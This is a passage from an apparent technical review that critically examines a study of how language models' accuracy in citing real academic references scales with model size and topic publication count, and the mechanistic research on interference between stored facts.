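Of the 38 models, 37 did better on topics with more publications. The median rank correlation between publication count and performance was 0.55, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. But this result rests on 24 topics, and those within a subject area are closely related. All the models were tested on the same topics, so if a few narrow ones happened to be hard for some other reason, nearly every model would show the same correlation.

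The exception is Grok 3, at −0.04. DeepSeek V4 Pro is also close to zero, at 0.02. Smith and colleagues suggest this is because it gets nearly everything right whatever the topic, but that can't be the whole explanation, since it scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural school dropout.

Fits within single families avoid comparing models from different companies, but they have very few data points. The published averages give these results:

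| Family | Models | Gain in quality per tenfold increase in size | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Gemma | 4 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Mistral | 3 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Qwen | 3 | 0.37 | 0.86 |

With only three points, an R² of at least 0.74 would occur by chance about a third of the time. Even the six Llama models cover only four sizes, and one of the two 405B models is a fine-tuned version of the other. Three families have similar slopes, which is more persuasive than the R² values, although Qwen's slope is much steeper. Smith and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's smallest model, which scored so low that the family's slope partly reflects the initial rise from near zero.

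They also compare these slopes with 0.41, the exponent their theory gives when γ_e and β_s are both 1, but the two measure different things. The 0.41 describes how fast the logarithm of the recalled fraction grows with size, while the slopes describe how fast the quality score grows. The unknown constant a of the logistic formula connects the two, so their ratio could take almost any value regardless of how a model uses its parameters. Three families have slopes that are 54% to 59% of 0.41, which they consider consistent with models using about half their parameters for things other than facts, but the comparison doesn't support that reading.

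### A model of unpublished size

Smith and colleagues list Mistral Medium 3.1 as a dense model with 250 billion parameters. They cite no source for the number, and it doesn't appear to have been public. Mistral's page for the model gives no parameter count, and *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), which also tested the model, lists its size as unknown. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* found that the company disclosed neither the size nor the architecture of the preceding version, Medium 3, though NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3 Overview* describes that version as dense. The first Medium model of this line with a known size is Medium 3.5, a dense model with 128 billion parameters according to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b* page.

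The overall result hardly depends on the parameter count used for Mistral Medium 3.1. Without this model, the R² for the models' average scores falls from 0.79 to 0.77 and the slope stays at 0.26. If it had 128 billion parameters, like its successor, the R² would stay at 0.79 and the slope at 0.26.

The Mistral family fit is more fragile. If Mistral Medium 3.1 were counted as having 128 billion parameters instead of 250 billion, the slope would still be 0.22, but R² would fall from 0.74 to 0.47. The lower end of the published R² range for single families, 0.74 to 0.94, therefore depends on an unconfirmed parameter count. The coverage of large dense models also depends on it, because the only models above 123 billion parameters in the main fit are Mistral Medium 3.1 and the two versions of Llama 405B.

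### Floor, ramp and ceiling

Smith and colleagues divide the curve into three regimes. In the lowest, the floor, models fill in a template. SourceVerify could confirm only 22 of the 215 references that Llama 3.2 1B gave. For political science, the model listed Robert Dahl's book *Polyarchy* (1971) in eight of its nine references, changing the publication year each time. Qwen3 8B used 62 different first-author surnames across 236 references, and the surname "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics.

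These outputs look more like the most common patterns in academic text than like noisy versions of the right answers. Size alone doesn't determine which models score at the floor. Qwen3 8B scored lower than Llama 3.2 1B, a model an eighth its size, while Llama 3.1 8B scored well above both.

On the ramp, quality rises steadily with size and publication count. SourceVerify fully verified 30% of the references from Llama 3.1 8B, 63% at 70 billion parameters and 72% from the base version of Llama 405B. The share it could not verify at all fell from 42% to 18% and then 13%. Most of the remaining references were cases in between, such as real papers with a wrong year or journal. A model can evidently recall a paper's title and still get other details wrong, so one reference may contain facts on both sides of the recall threshold.

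The evidence for a ceiling is much weaker. No dense model averaged more than 0.70. Scatter around the fit should shrink near a ceiling, but it was largest, at 0.20, in the top third of the fit's predictions. Smith and colleagues instead cite closed models, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 at 0.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.81. But the sizes of these models are unknown, so we can't tell whether recall levels off with size. Li estimates the sizes from factual accuracy, so using those estimates would make the argument circular.

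Relevance also accounts for part of the apparent plateau. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest authenticity score of all 38 models, 0.92, but its quality score is more than a tenth lower because Kimi K2 judged some of its references to be off topic or only partly relevant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, has the highest quality score, 0.85, despite a lower authenticity score of 0.89. Authenticity is arguably the more important of the two measures for a theory of recall, and these models have little room to improve on it.

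### What the publication count measures

The theory uses S as a stand-in for frequency, but S also determines how many correct answers there are. When a model is asked for ten works on education, any of 5.9 million would be correct, but only 32 works are on the exact topic of preventing school dropout in rural areas.

This alone could produce the main pattern. Suppose a model knows one in every thousand works on every topic, regardless of how often each work appears in its training data. It then knows about 5,900 works on education but probably none of the 32 on rural school dropout, and it can list ten correct references only for topics with at least 10,000 works. A larger model that knows one in a hundred can do so for topics with at least 1,000 works. Recall would improve with publication count, and larger models would list correct references for smaller topics, even if a fact's frequency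 were unrelated to the strength of its signal.

Another weakness of the count is that S measures how common a phrase is as well as how large a field is, because OpenAlex searched titles and abstracts for the topic's words. "Climate change" has 1.2 million works and "Environmental science" has 247,835, although climate change is part of environmental science. "Political science" has fewer works than "Renewable energy", probably because political scientists seldom name their discipline in an abstract.

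Most of these models' training data are not public, so no one outside the companies can replace S with actual counts for them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that S could mean something different for each model family, because the companies' data may differ. They also describe the study as correlational, because they couldn't change how often a concept appears while keeping the model the same. Kandpal and colleagues came close to doing this by deleting documents and retraining a model, so their experiment is better evidence than the topic coefficient that frequency itself matters.

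### Larger models recall less-cited papers

Smith and colleagues partly address the problem with S. If frequency in the training data controls recall, small models should know only the most-cited papers on a topic, and larger models should also know less-cited ones. To test this, they looked up the citation counts of the references that SourceVerify had confirmed. They kept only the ten dense models for which they could match at least 50 papers in OpenAlex.

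The median confirmed paper from Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations. For Llama 3.1 405B, the median was 806 for the base version and 589 for the fine-tuned one. Across the ten models, the median roughly halved with each tenfold increase in size (slope −0.35 on logarithmic scales, R² = 0.59). About 10% of the references had no reliable match in OpenAlex. These are probably obscure papers, and larger models are likely to produce more of them, so the true difference may be bigger.

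The high medians show that the models are more likely to recall famous works than obscure ones. If a model recalled a random share of every literature, the median citation count would be far below 589, because most papers receive few citations.

Citation counts are also a better stand-in for frequency here than for many other facts. Li found that they poorly predicted whether models recognize a researcher, since two people with similar counts could get completely different results. The results seemed to depend on how many documents state the particular fact being asked about. But each citation of a paper normally repeats its title, authors and year, the details SourceVerify checks.

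The trend with size is harder to interpret because each model's median pools its confirmed references from all 24 topics, although Smith and colleagues call the test within-topic. Larger models get more references right on narrow topics, where even the best-known papers have fewer citations than the classics of economics. This would lower their medians even if they recalled the same kind of paper within each topic as smaller models do. Comparing the models topic by topic would show whether the trend holds within topics, and the public data should allow this, at least for topics on which small models get enough references right.

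### Other prompts and other facts

All these scores came from a single English prompt, and different prompts can give very different results. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models 144 research questions, such as what evidence supports a given claim, and requested each answer as a paragraph with a fixed number of references. Their software could confirm only 6.8% of the references from Llama 3.1 8B, which reached 30% in the test by Smith and colleagues.

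The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the questions were more specific and Zhao and colleagues used different databases and a different matching rule. They left 56% of Llama's references unresolved, and a manual check suggests that a minority of such references are real. The prompt also had a large effect within their study. Restricting publication dates to a recent period, typically five years, cut the confirmed share from 38% to 12% for Claude Sonnet and from 6.8% to 1.1% for Llama. Asking for a survey of the literature raised Claude Sonnet's share to 47.5% and lowered Llama's to 3.8%.

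The constant of −5.19 therefore applies to one prompt and one kind of fact, and the two slopes may also differ for others. Smith and colleagues say their coefficients shouldn't be taken as universal. References may be more common in training data than other facts, and their rigid format makes it easy for a model to produce something plausible.

The effect of size extends beyond references. In Li's test, which used short questions on subjects such as geography, history and the founding years of institutions, the logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy across 93 open models. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B lie above the trend in both tests, so whatever sets them apart is not specific to academic citations. On Li's questions, they were as accurate as the trend predicts for models about four times their size. Li's test can't confirm the other half of the formula, the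 effect of how often facts appear in training data, because its tiers of difficulty are based on which models could answer each question.

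## What does the fitted formula say about rare and frequent topics?

The fitted formula is easier to interpret in terms of odds, quality/(1 − quality). A quality of 0.5 has odds of 1, and a quality of 0.8 has odds of 4. Undoing the logistic curve gives

quality/(1 − quality) = e^(1.48·log₁₀P + 0.46·log₁₀S − 5.19) ≈ 0.0056 · P^0.64 · S^0.20

The exponents are the two slopes divided by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10. Doubling a model's size multiplies the odds by 1.56 on every topic, while doubling a topic's publication count multiplies them by only 1.15. Tenfold increases multiply the odds by 4.4 for model size and 1.6 for publication count.

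### Predicted scores

Smith and colleagues published few predictions for particular sizes and topics. The scores in this table, like the other figures derived from the formula below, are calculations from their rounded coefficients and not results they reported:

| Model size | 1,000 works | 1,000,000 works | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
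| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
| 4 trillion | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.13 |

Of the topics tested, insecticide-treated bed nets (1,331 works) is close to the first column, and climate change (1.2 million works) is close to the second. The last row is an extrapolation because the largest dense model had 405 billion parameters.

As models grow, the larger gains shift from frequent topics to rare ones. Going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters raises the score by 0.32 on the frequent topic and 0.18 on the rare one. Going from 405 billion to 4 trillion raises it by only 0.14 on the frequent topic and by 0.31 on the rare one. Each step multiplies the odds by the same factor on both topics, but the frequent topic already scores 0.81 at 405 billion parameters, so its score has little room to rise.

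The difference between the two topics is largest for medium-sized models. At quality q, the logistic curve has a slope of q(1 − q), so a tenfold increase in publications adds roughly 0.46·q(1 − q) to quality. The increase is 0.115 at a quality of 0.5, but only 0.04 at 0.1 or 0.9. Sensitivity to frequency therefore forms an upside-down U when plotted against quality. Any S-shaped curve has this property, so finding it in real models is not evidence for interference in particular.

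In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital. Seventeen of the models gave the memorized answer instead of the false one clearly more often for countries whose names are common in ordinary text. Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 32B showed no such correlation, although in Smith and colleagues' test both did better on topics with more publications. This fits the upside-down U, since most models above about a billion parameters know the world's capitals, while these two often get references wrong.

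But the experiment measured how models choose between memory and the prompt, not recall alone. Fouilhé and colleagues also suggest that models trained on far more data may store even rare countries robustly, or that the word counts used in the study don't match Qwen's training data. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for the older Pythia models, and the formula has no term for the amount of training data.

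Grok 3 is harder to explain because its scores show no relation to publication count, even though its average quality of 0.69 should make it almost as sensitive to frequency as a model can be.

### How much size makes up for rarity

Setting the odds to 1 gives the publication count S* at which a model of a given size reaches a quality of 0.5:

log₁₀S* = (5.19 − 1.48·log₁₀P)/0.46

A model with 8 billion parameters would need a topic with about 240 million works, 28 times as many as the largest topic in the test. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 220,000 works, and one with 405 billion would need about 800.

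Smith and colleagues give the same expression but describe it as the required increase in log₁₀S, when it is the required level. The increase is that level minus the topic's current log₁₀S. For a 70-billion-parameter model and a topic with 1,000 publications, the level is 5.35 and the increase is 2.35, so the topic would need about 220 times as many publications.

The size slope divided by the publication slope is 3.2. In the fitted formula, a tenfold increase in size (P) therefore has the same effect as about a 1,650-fold increase in publications (S), and S* falls as P^(−3.2).

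These thresholds are much less certain than the predicted scores. Because the odds grow only as the fifth root of S, a model with half the predicted odds needs 2⁵, or 32, times as many publications to reach the same score. The formula predicts an average score of 0.17 for a model with 8 billion parameters, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32. Adjusting the constant to match Llama's average lowers the model's threshold from 240 million publications to about 2.4 million.

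The trade-off between model size and number of publications also depends on the scoring. In the simpler fit based on exact titles, the ratio of the slopes is 4.0, so a tenfold increase in model size has the same effect as a 10,000-fold increase in publications. Under this fit, a 405-billion-parameter model reaches 0.5 on a topic with only 16 works. Part of the difference arises because a correct title is easier to produce than a relevant reference with correct details.

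### Extrapolating to very rare topics

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is about four times the size of the largest dense model, was not used to fit the formula, so its scores can test the formula's predictions. It scored 0.90 on climate change, where the formula predicts 0.91, and 0.43 on rural school dropout (32 works), where the formula predicts 0.56. A score based on ten references can easily be off by 0.13. Across all 24 topics, the model averaged 0.85, and the formula predicts 0.82.

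The formula therefore predicts this model's overall score well, but it is much worse at predicting on which topics the model scores poorly. Predicted scores rise from 0.56 on the rarest topic to 0.94 on the most common, but the actual scores have almost no correlation with publication count.

Smith and colleagues then estimate how large a model would have to be to score 0.90 on rural school dropout. Their answer is about 50 trillion parameters, some 30 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The printed coefficients give a smaller number. A quality of 0.90 has odds of 9, whose natural logarithm is 2.20, so

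log₁₀P = (2.20 + 5.19 − 0.46·log₁₀32)/1.48 ≈ 4.52

or about 33 trillion parameters. Rounding in the coefficients could raise this to 35 trillion at most, and Smith and colleagues don't show the calculation behind their figure.

Other reasonable starting points move the answer much further:

| Calculation | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Printed coefficients | 33 trillion |
| Figure given by Smith and colleagues | 50 trillion |
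| Starting from DeepSeek V4 Pro's actual score of 0.43 | 76 trillion |
| The same, with the size slope 14% higher or lower | 47 or 142 trillion |
| Fit based on exact titles | 3.9 trillion |

The 14% is the standard error of the size effect across the 16 models' average scores. In the last row, the target is instead for 90% of the titles to be real, regardless of whether the other details are right or the papers are relevant.

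For comparison, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about a twelfth of 33 trillion. Li's highest estimate for a closed model is 5.3 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 Pro (90% range: 1.7 to 17 trillion).

Smith and colleagues expect the true requirement to be higher than 50 trillion because mixture-of-experts models score below dense models of the same total size. Nine of the twelve they tested score below the formula's prediction, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, the one they extrapolate from, scores slightly above it.

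The topic is also a poor target for this kind of calculation because OpenAlex has only 32 matching works. A perfect answer must include almost a third of them, or relevant papers that don't use the topic's exact words. A general estimate of how much larger a model must be to improve through size alone is easier to defend. On any topic, raising quality from 0.1 to 0.9 multiplies the odds by 81, which takes about 930 times as many parameters if the size slope stays the same.

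### How slowly the signal grows

In the theory, the slope ratio of 3.2 equals γ_e/(2β_sδ), so a fact's signal grows as S^0.16 at most. It grows that fast only if effective dimensions grow in proportion to parameters (γ_e = 1). If they grow only as fast as the model's width (γ_e = 0.4), the signal grows as S^0.06.

Both exponents are very small. The largest topic in the test has about 270,000 times as many publications as the smallest, but its facts would have a signal only about seven times as strong under the first exponent and 2.2 times as strong under the second. This is compatible with the claim that signal grows with frequency, because the theory doesn't predict how fast it should grow. The exponents could be small because of a low δ, which relates frequency to publication count, or a low β_s, which relates signal to frequency.

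Some of Li's results suggest a low δ. Li asked 140 models about 345 computer scientists and compared recognition with citation counts. Average recognition was 0.16 for researchers with 100 to 499 citations and 0.38 for those with 1,000 to 4,999. That tenfold increase in citations multiplied the odds of recognition by 3.2, twice the effect of a tenfold increase in a topic's publications. A researcher's citation count is probably a better measure of the frequency of facts about them than the size of a literature is of the frequency of any one paper.

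Frequent mentions of a subject also don't reinforce every fact about it equally. For obscure places and institutions, models gave the right name 30% of the time and the right founding year 26% of the time. For the most prominent ones, the figures were 73% and 47%. Li points out that people mention a famous bridge thousands of times, but few of those mentions include the year it opened.

The citation counts of recalled papers give a rough estimate of both exponents. In Smith and colleagues' test, the median count fell in proportion to model size to the power −0.35. If citations are proportional to frequency and the median is proportional to the recall threshold, then γ_e/(2β_s) is 0.35. With the ratio of 3.2, this gives a δ of 0.11, whatever γ_e is. Ten times as many publications would then make each fact only 1.3 times as frequent.

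The same calculation gives a β_s of 1.43 if γ_e is 1, or 0.57 if γ_e is 0.4. Both values are well above 0.41, below which the noise floor depends on the number of stored concepts. But a β_s of 1.43 would mean the signal grows faster than frequency, which is hard to reconcile with a model learning less from sentences it already predicts well. β_s is 1 or less only if γ_e is at most 0.7. The estimate is also rough because the medians combine papers from all 24 topics.

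Direct counts of training documents suggest a lower β_s than citations do. In Kandpal and colleagues' test of BLOOM, a thousandfold increase in relevant documents multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.7, close to the factor of 4.0 that the formula gives for a thousandfold increase in publications. If γ_e is 1 and model size matters as much for those trivia questions as it does for references, β_s would be about 0.15, which is roughly a tenth of the estimate from citations and well below 0.41.

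Kandpal and colleagues' counts are closer to the theory's definition of frequency, but they include documents that mention Dante and Florence without stating that Dante was born there. This noise makes the effect of frequency look weaker than it is. The existing data leave β_s uncertain by about a factor of ten.

### Data, retrieval and benchmark scores

Smith and colleagues expect adding or selecting training data to help most with concepts near the noise floor, where "a modest increase in signal suffices". Whether the increase in data is also modest depends on δ. Under the formula, raising a 70-billion-parameter model from 0.25 to 0.5 on a topic with 1,000 works requires 220 times as many publications. Making each existing fact 1.8 times as frequent would have the same effect if δ is 0.11, but each fact would have to appear 220 times as often if δ is 1. With δ at 0.11, repeating a selected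 set of facts would therefore require far less additional text than collecting more literature.

More data is also the right remedy only for facts the model hasn't stored. When a model has stored a fact but fails to recall it, *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) recommends post-training or methods applied when the question is asked.

For concepts far below the noise floor, Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval, which supplies relevant documents along with the question. According to the formula, a larger model should need this help on fewer topics, and mostly on rare ones. Larger models can still benefit more from retrieval by some measures. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on varying amounts of text and gave them document collections of different sizes. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more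 in small models with little training, but it raised accuracy more in larger models with more training. One possible reason is that a larger model lacks less knowledge but makes better use of the documents it receives.

Average benchmark scores can hide the remaining failures on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average of 0.85 includes a score of 0.43 on rural school dropout, and a benchmark with few such topics would give them even less weight. Progress on a benchmark can also come from abilities other than recall. Li found that, among open models of the same size, scores rose by about two percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require reasoning, but by only 0.03 points a month on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Scores on Li's own questions showed no clear improvement across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026,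 after Li accounted for size. A newer model can therefore be much better at reasoning than an older one of the same size without knowing a larger number of obscure facts.

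## Is there interference of this kind inside real models?

Smith and colleagues tested the theory only indirectly, through the scores that models got for their references. They assume that N_eff is far smaller than the number of parameters, but they never measured N_eff. Their evidence for the mechanism comes from other research, which we can use to check whether stored facts overlap, whether the overlap shrinks as models grow, and whether rare facts have a weaker signal.

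### Overlap between tokens

The main evidence they cite on overlap is *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. In that paper, Liu, Liu and Gore adapted the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, using 1,000 features and a width m between 10 and 100. The i-th most common feature is present with probability proportional to i^(−α). Liu, Liu and Gore controlled the amount of superposition by varying weight decay, a part of the training rule that shrinks weights. They could also reverse it, so that it pushed the length of every feature's vector towards 1.

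With large weight decay, the network gave vectors to roughly the m most common features and none to the rest, which is called weak superposition. The error is the combined frequency of the missing features, which falls as m^(−(α − 1)) if α is above 1. With reversed weight decay, nearly every feature got a vector and the vectors overlapped, which is called strong superposition. As long as the frequencies were fairly even, the average squared overlap was 1/m, and the error also fell as 1/m.

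Under weak superposition, a rare feature fails because it has no vector, as in the capacity-allocation account. Under strong superposition, it has a vector, but interference causes errors when it is read, as in the signal-to-noise account. In the strong regime, the lengths of the vectors cluster on either side of 1, and common features are more likely to be on the longer side. This contradicts Smith and colleagues' assumption that signal strength grows as a power of frequency.

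The noise may differ more than the signal between common and rare features. In a model of width m, about m²/2 of the vectors, mostly those of common features, spread out so evenly that their overlaps are nearly equal. For a width of 1,536, that is about 1.2 million vectors. Liu, Liu and Gore suggest that when frequencies are very uneven, the common features overlap much less than the rare ones. Recall would still get worse with rarity, but partly because the noise floor is higher for rare features, whereas Smith and colleagues assume the same floor for every concept.

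Liu, Liu and Gore then measured the vectors in the language model heads of four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The head is the last table of weights in a model and has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of its final vector with that token's row. They scaled the rows to length 1 and found that the average squared overlap between them was roughly one over the model's width.

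This is weaker support for the theory than it may seem. Random directions have the same average, so an untrained model with random weights would also pass the test. For 50,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound means the average can't fall below 92% of the value for random directions. The measurement does rule out a head whose rows are bunched together, which would have made interference worse than the theory assumes. Smith and colleagues also cite the paper for nearly equal overlaps in language models, but its main results show these only for the toy network and give only average overlaps for the language models.

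The larger problem is that tokens aren't facts. A head may have a row for "Florence", but it has no row for the fact that Dante was born there. Vocabularies also consist mostly of common pieces of text, so they contain few rare items of any kind. Liu, Liu and Gore themselves call treating tokens as features a "naive mapping".

Liu, Liu and Gore also found that the part of a model's prediction error that depends on size falls as width to the power −0.91, close to the −1 expected under strong superposition. But this error is averaged over ordinary text, in which rare facts have little weight. They also acknowledge that errors due to limited depth could follow the same trend, since deeper models tend to be wider.

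### Facts in a table of weights

A fact links one vector to another, so the tables of weights between vectors are a better place to look for interference between facts. Researchers often model such a table as an associative memory. Each question x, such as "the capital of France", has a vector eₓ, and each answer y has a vector u_y. To store a fact, we multiply every number in u_y by every number in eₓ and add the products to the table. Multiplying the table by eₓ then returns the right answer's vector plus the vectors of all other stored answers, each scaled by how much its question's vector overlaps with eₓ. The model picks the answer whose vector has the largest inner product with the result.

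Trained networks can have this structure. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) plots the weight tables of small trained models, and the readings are high for the correct pairs and low for the others.

Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, worked out when recall fails in such a table if the question and answer vectors are random. They gave each fact x its own strength q(x). Apart from constants and logarithms, recall fails when

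d · q(x)² ≤ p* · Σ q(x′)²

where d is the width, p* is the share of the most common answer, and the sum runs over all stored facts. A fact therefore needs a strength of at least √(p* · Σq²/d). This is the 1/√N_eff noise floor with the strength of the competitors included, and here it follows from a proof.

They also considered strengths that grow as a power ρ of frequency, which plays the role of β_s. The error then falls as

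d^(−(α − 1)/(2ρα))

provided that 2ρα is above 1, which is the same condition as for β_s (above 0.41 for a Zipf exponent of 1.23). The number of recalled facts grows as d^(1/(2ρα)), which is Smith and colleagues' formula for the critical rank if N_eff is the width. The algebra of the signal-to-noise account therefore holds in at least one plausible model of how transformers store facts.

But the same analysis shows that weighting facts by frequency wastes space, because common facts end up far stronger than they need to be and interfere with rare ones. Storing only about d/log d of the most frequent facts, all at equal strength, works better. The error then falls as d^(−(α − 1)), and Cabannes and colleagues proved that no choice of strengths can improve on this rate in general. In their simulation with 100 facts and α = 2, the error fell as d^(−1/4) when strength was proportional to frequency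 and as d^(−1) when only the most frequent facts were stored. With a Zipf exponent of 1.23, a tenfold increase in d would multiply the number of recalled facts by 2.5 under frequency weighting and by almost ten when only the most frequent facts are stored.

A table that makes the best use of its space behaves as the capacity-allocation account describes, even though interference limits that space. The two accounts differ on whether a rare fact is stored weakly or not at all, and which of these happens depends on training.

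Cabannes and colleagues derived an approximate rule for training on one example at a time. Each time a fact appears, its strength q grows by

γ/(1 + e^q/M)

where γ is the learning rate (the size of each update) and M is the number of possible answers. The growth slows as the model gets better at predicting the fact. In their example, the resulting strengths were close to a power of frequency, with an exponent of 1 for a learning rate of 0.001, 0.35 for a rate of 0.1 and 0.05 for a rate of 10. So the signal exponent isn't a fixed property of neural networks. Large batches push it towards 1, while Adam pushes it towards 0. Developers of language models typically use both large batches and Adam-like algorithms, so this theory doesn't narrow down β_s much for real models.

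### How many facts fit

Cabannes and colleagues' table has d² weights but holds only about d facts. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that a table of the same size can hold about d² facts, up to logarithmic factors, if every fact has a different answer.

A stored fact contributes to the score of a wrong answer through two overlaps, one between the questions and one between the answers. Each is typically 1/√d, so their product is 1/d, and N facts of equal strength produce noise of √N/d, about the same as in the square tables of Pence and colleagues. The table therefore has d² effective dimensions. But if a stored fact has the same wrong answer we are scoring, the overlap between the answers is 1, and the fact contributes 1/√d instead of 1/d.

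In a simple table, answers shared by many facts are the worst source of interference. For a width of 1,536 and 100,000 facts with different answers, the noise is about 0.21, against a signal of 1. If 1,000 of the facts are about people born in London, these facts alone add noise of √(1,000/1,536), or 0.81, to the score for London when the question is about somebody born elsewhere. London would then score higher than the right answer about 12% of the time.

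Feed-forward blocks can avoid this problem because they apply a nonlinear function between two tables. Nichani and colleagues showed that such a block can imitate a memory that raises the overlap between questions to a power k, which makes small overlaps almost vanish. An overlap of 0.026, typical for a width of 1,536, becomes 0.0007 when squared. A block with m units between the tables can hold about m·d facts, and different facts can share an answer.

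One test of this used one-layer transformers of many shapes. Each prompt contained a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens, and the model had to produce the matching answer. The largest set of facts that a model could learn with at least 99% accuracy grew in proportion to its total number of parameters. A model with fewer attention parameters could learn the same set if it had more feed-forward parameters, as long as it had enough attention parameters to pick out the subject and relation. The facts were random and the models tiny, so the experiment shows what the architecture can do rather than how a language model uses it.

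### Interference between edited facts

Knowledge editing gives more direct evidence about facts in real language models. It changes a fact by adjusting the weights of a feed-forward block, without retraining the model. A single edit usually works, but models become unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits with common methods such as ROME and MEMIT.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, traced this to overlap between facts. Inside a feed-forward block, each fact has a key, the vector that the second table of weights turns into an output. Suppose n edits change the outputs for keys k₁ to kₙ by δ₁ to δₙ. The output for another fact, with key kⱼ, then shifts by

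p(k₁, kⱼ)·δ₁ + … + p(kₙ, kⱼ)·δₙ

where p measures the overlap between two keys. If all the overlaps were 0, no edit would affect any other fact. Otherwise the shifts can add up until the model loses facts that nobody edited.

Hu and colleagues measured these overlaps in GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and three generations of Llama. Keys overlapped in every layer of every model, but less in larger models. They suggest that the smaller overlap is why larger models answer factual questions better. These overlaps are between facts rather than tokens, so they are the best evidence so far for the kind of interference the theory describes.

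However, the trend with size is partly built into the measurement. Editing methods compare keys after whitening, a transformation that makes the keys from a large sample of text vary equally in every direction. In D dimensions, whitened keys have an average squared length of D, and p² averages about 1/D for any set of typical keys, whatever the model has learned. Larger models have more dimensions, so their average overlap would fall even if they didn't arrange facts any better. Hu and colleagues did not find superposition in the unwhitened space.

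The distribution of overlaps has a much sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than the bell curve that random directions would produce, so most pairs of facts hardly overlap while a few overlap a lot. A fact in such a model therefore gets much of its interference from a small number of neighbours. This fits poorly with treating noise as the sum of many small, independent contributions, and it means that two equally frequent facts could be subject to very different levels of noise.

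Editing also differs from ordinary training in that an edit writes a fact into the weights without repairing the damage to others, whereas training returns to common facts repeatedly and can correct the damage. The failure of edited models shows that facts share weights, but it doesn't show that interference prevents an unedited model from recalling a rare fact.

### A subject as the sum of its attributes

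All these theories treat the vectors for subjects as random or nearly so. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied networks that can learn them. They proved that a one-layer transformer can then store R facts about each of N subjects using vectors with only about R·log N dimensions. Each subject's vector is a sum of vectors for its attributes, such as its birthplace and occupation. The feed-forward block only selects the attribute that matches the relation in the question and doesn't store any facts itself.

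Storing the facts still takes about as many parameters as it would in an associative memory, because each subject needs its own vector. Most of these parameters are in the table of subject vectors rather than in the feed-forward block.

Training does find this kind of solution. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on 4,096 subjects with 2 to 16 random facts each. With 16 facts per subject, 128 dimensions were enough when the network could learn the subject vectors, but it needed 512 when the vectors were frozen at random values. They also varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, with eight facts per subject. The required number of dimensions grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects for learned vectors and as a power of that number for frozen ones.

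They then froze a trained feed-forward block, invented a completely new set of facts and built new subject vectors from the new attributes. The frozen block answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts correctly, which it could not have done if it had stored the old facts in its own weights.

In this design, interference with a fact comes mainly from the other attributes of the same subject, whereas the theory of Smith and colleagues counts interference from all the other concepts in the model. Adding a million other subjects matters little here, because the required dimension grows only logarithmically with the number of subjects. A famous subject might even face more interference than an obscure one if it has more attributes, which is the reverse of what we observe. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their setting leaves out frequency, so it can't explain by itself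 why rare facts fail.

When their networks stored 16 facts per subject in only 24 to 48 dimensions, 78% to 84% of the errors were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation, like giving someone's birthplace when asked for their occupation. At 48 dimensions, the right answer still typically ranked third out of 4,096. With frozen random vectors, only 39% of errors were of this kind, compared with 84% for learned vectors at about the same accuracy (0.57). So interference doesn't have to behave like random noise, and the type of error can reveal how a network stores facts.

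Nobody seems to have applied this test to references. When a model cites a real paper with the wrong journal, SourceVerify's verdicts show that the journal is wrong, but not whether that journal published another paper by the same author or a similar paper.

Plausible mistakes can also arise with no interference. Nichani and colleagues trained a simplified transformer in which all token vectors were perpendicular. Partway through training, it ignored the subject and gave any answer that suited the relation, like a model that names a random capital when asked for the capital of France. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) also studies how a memory with perpendicular vectors learns common and rare facts. The templates that Smith and colleagues found in the smallest models could therefore come from incomplete learning rather than a high noise floor.

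Ravfogel and colleagues looked for their structure in five language models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. They trained a simple linear map to predict the first token of an attribute from the subject's vector, then tested it on subjects left out of training. One measure of success, mean reciprocal rank, averages 1 when the correct token ranks first, 1/2 when it ranks second, and so on. At the best layer it ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people, far better than chance. On a separate set of facts that three of the models could already recall, the map ranked the correct token first 53% to 55% of the time, at least three times as often as always giving the most common answer would.

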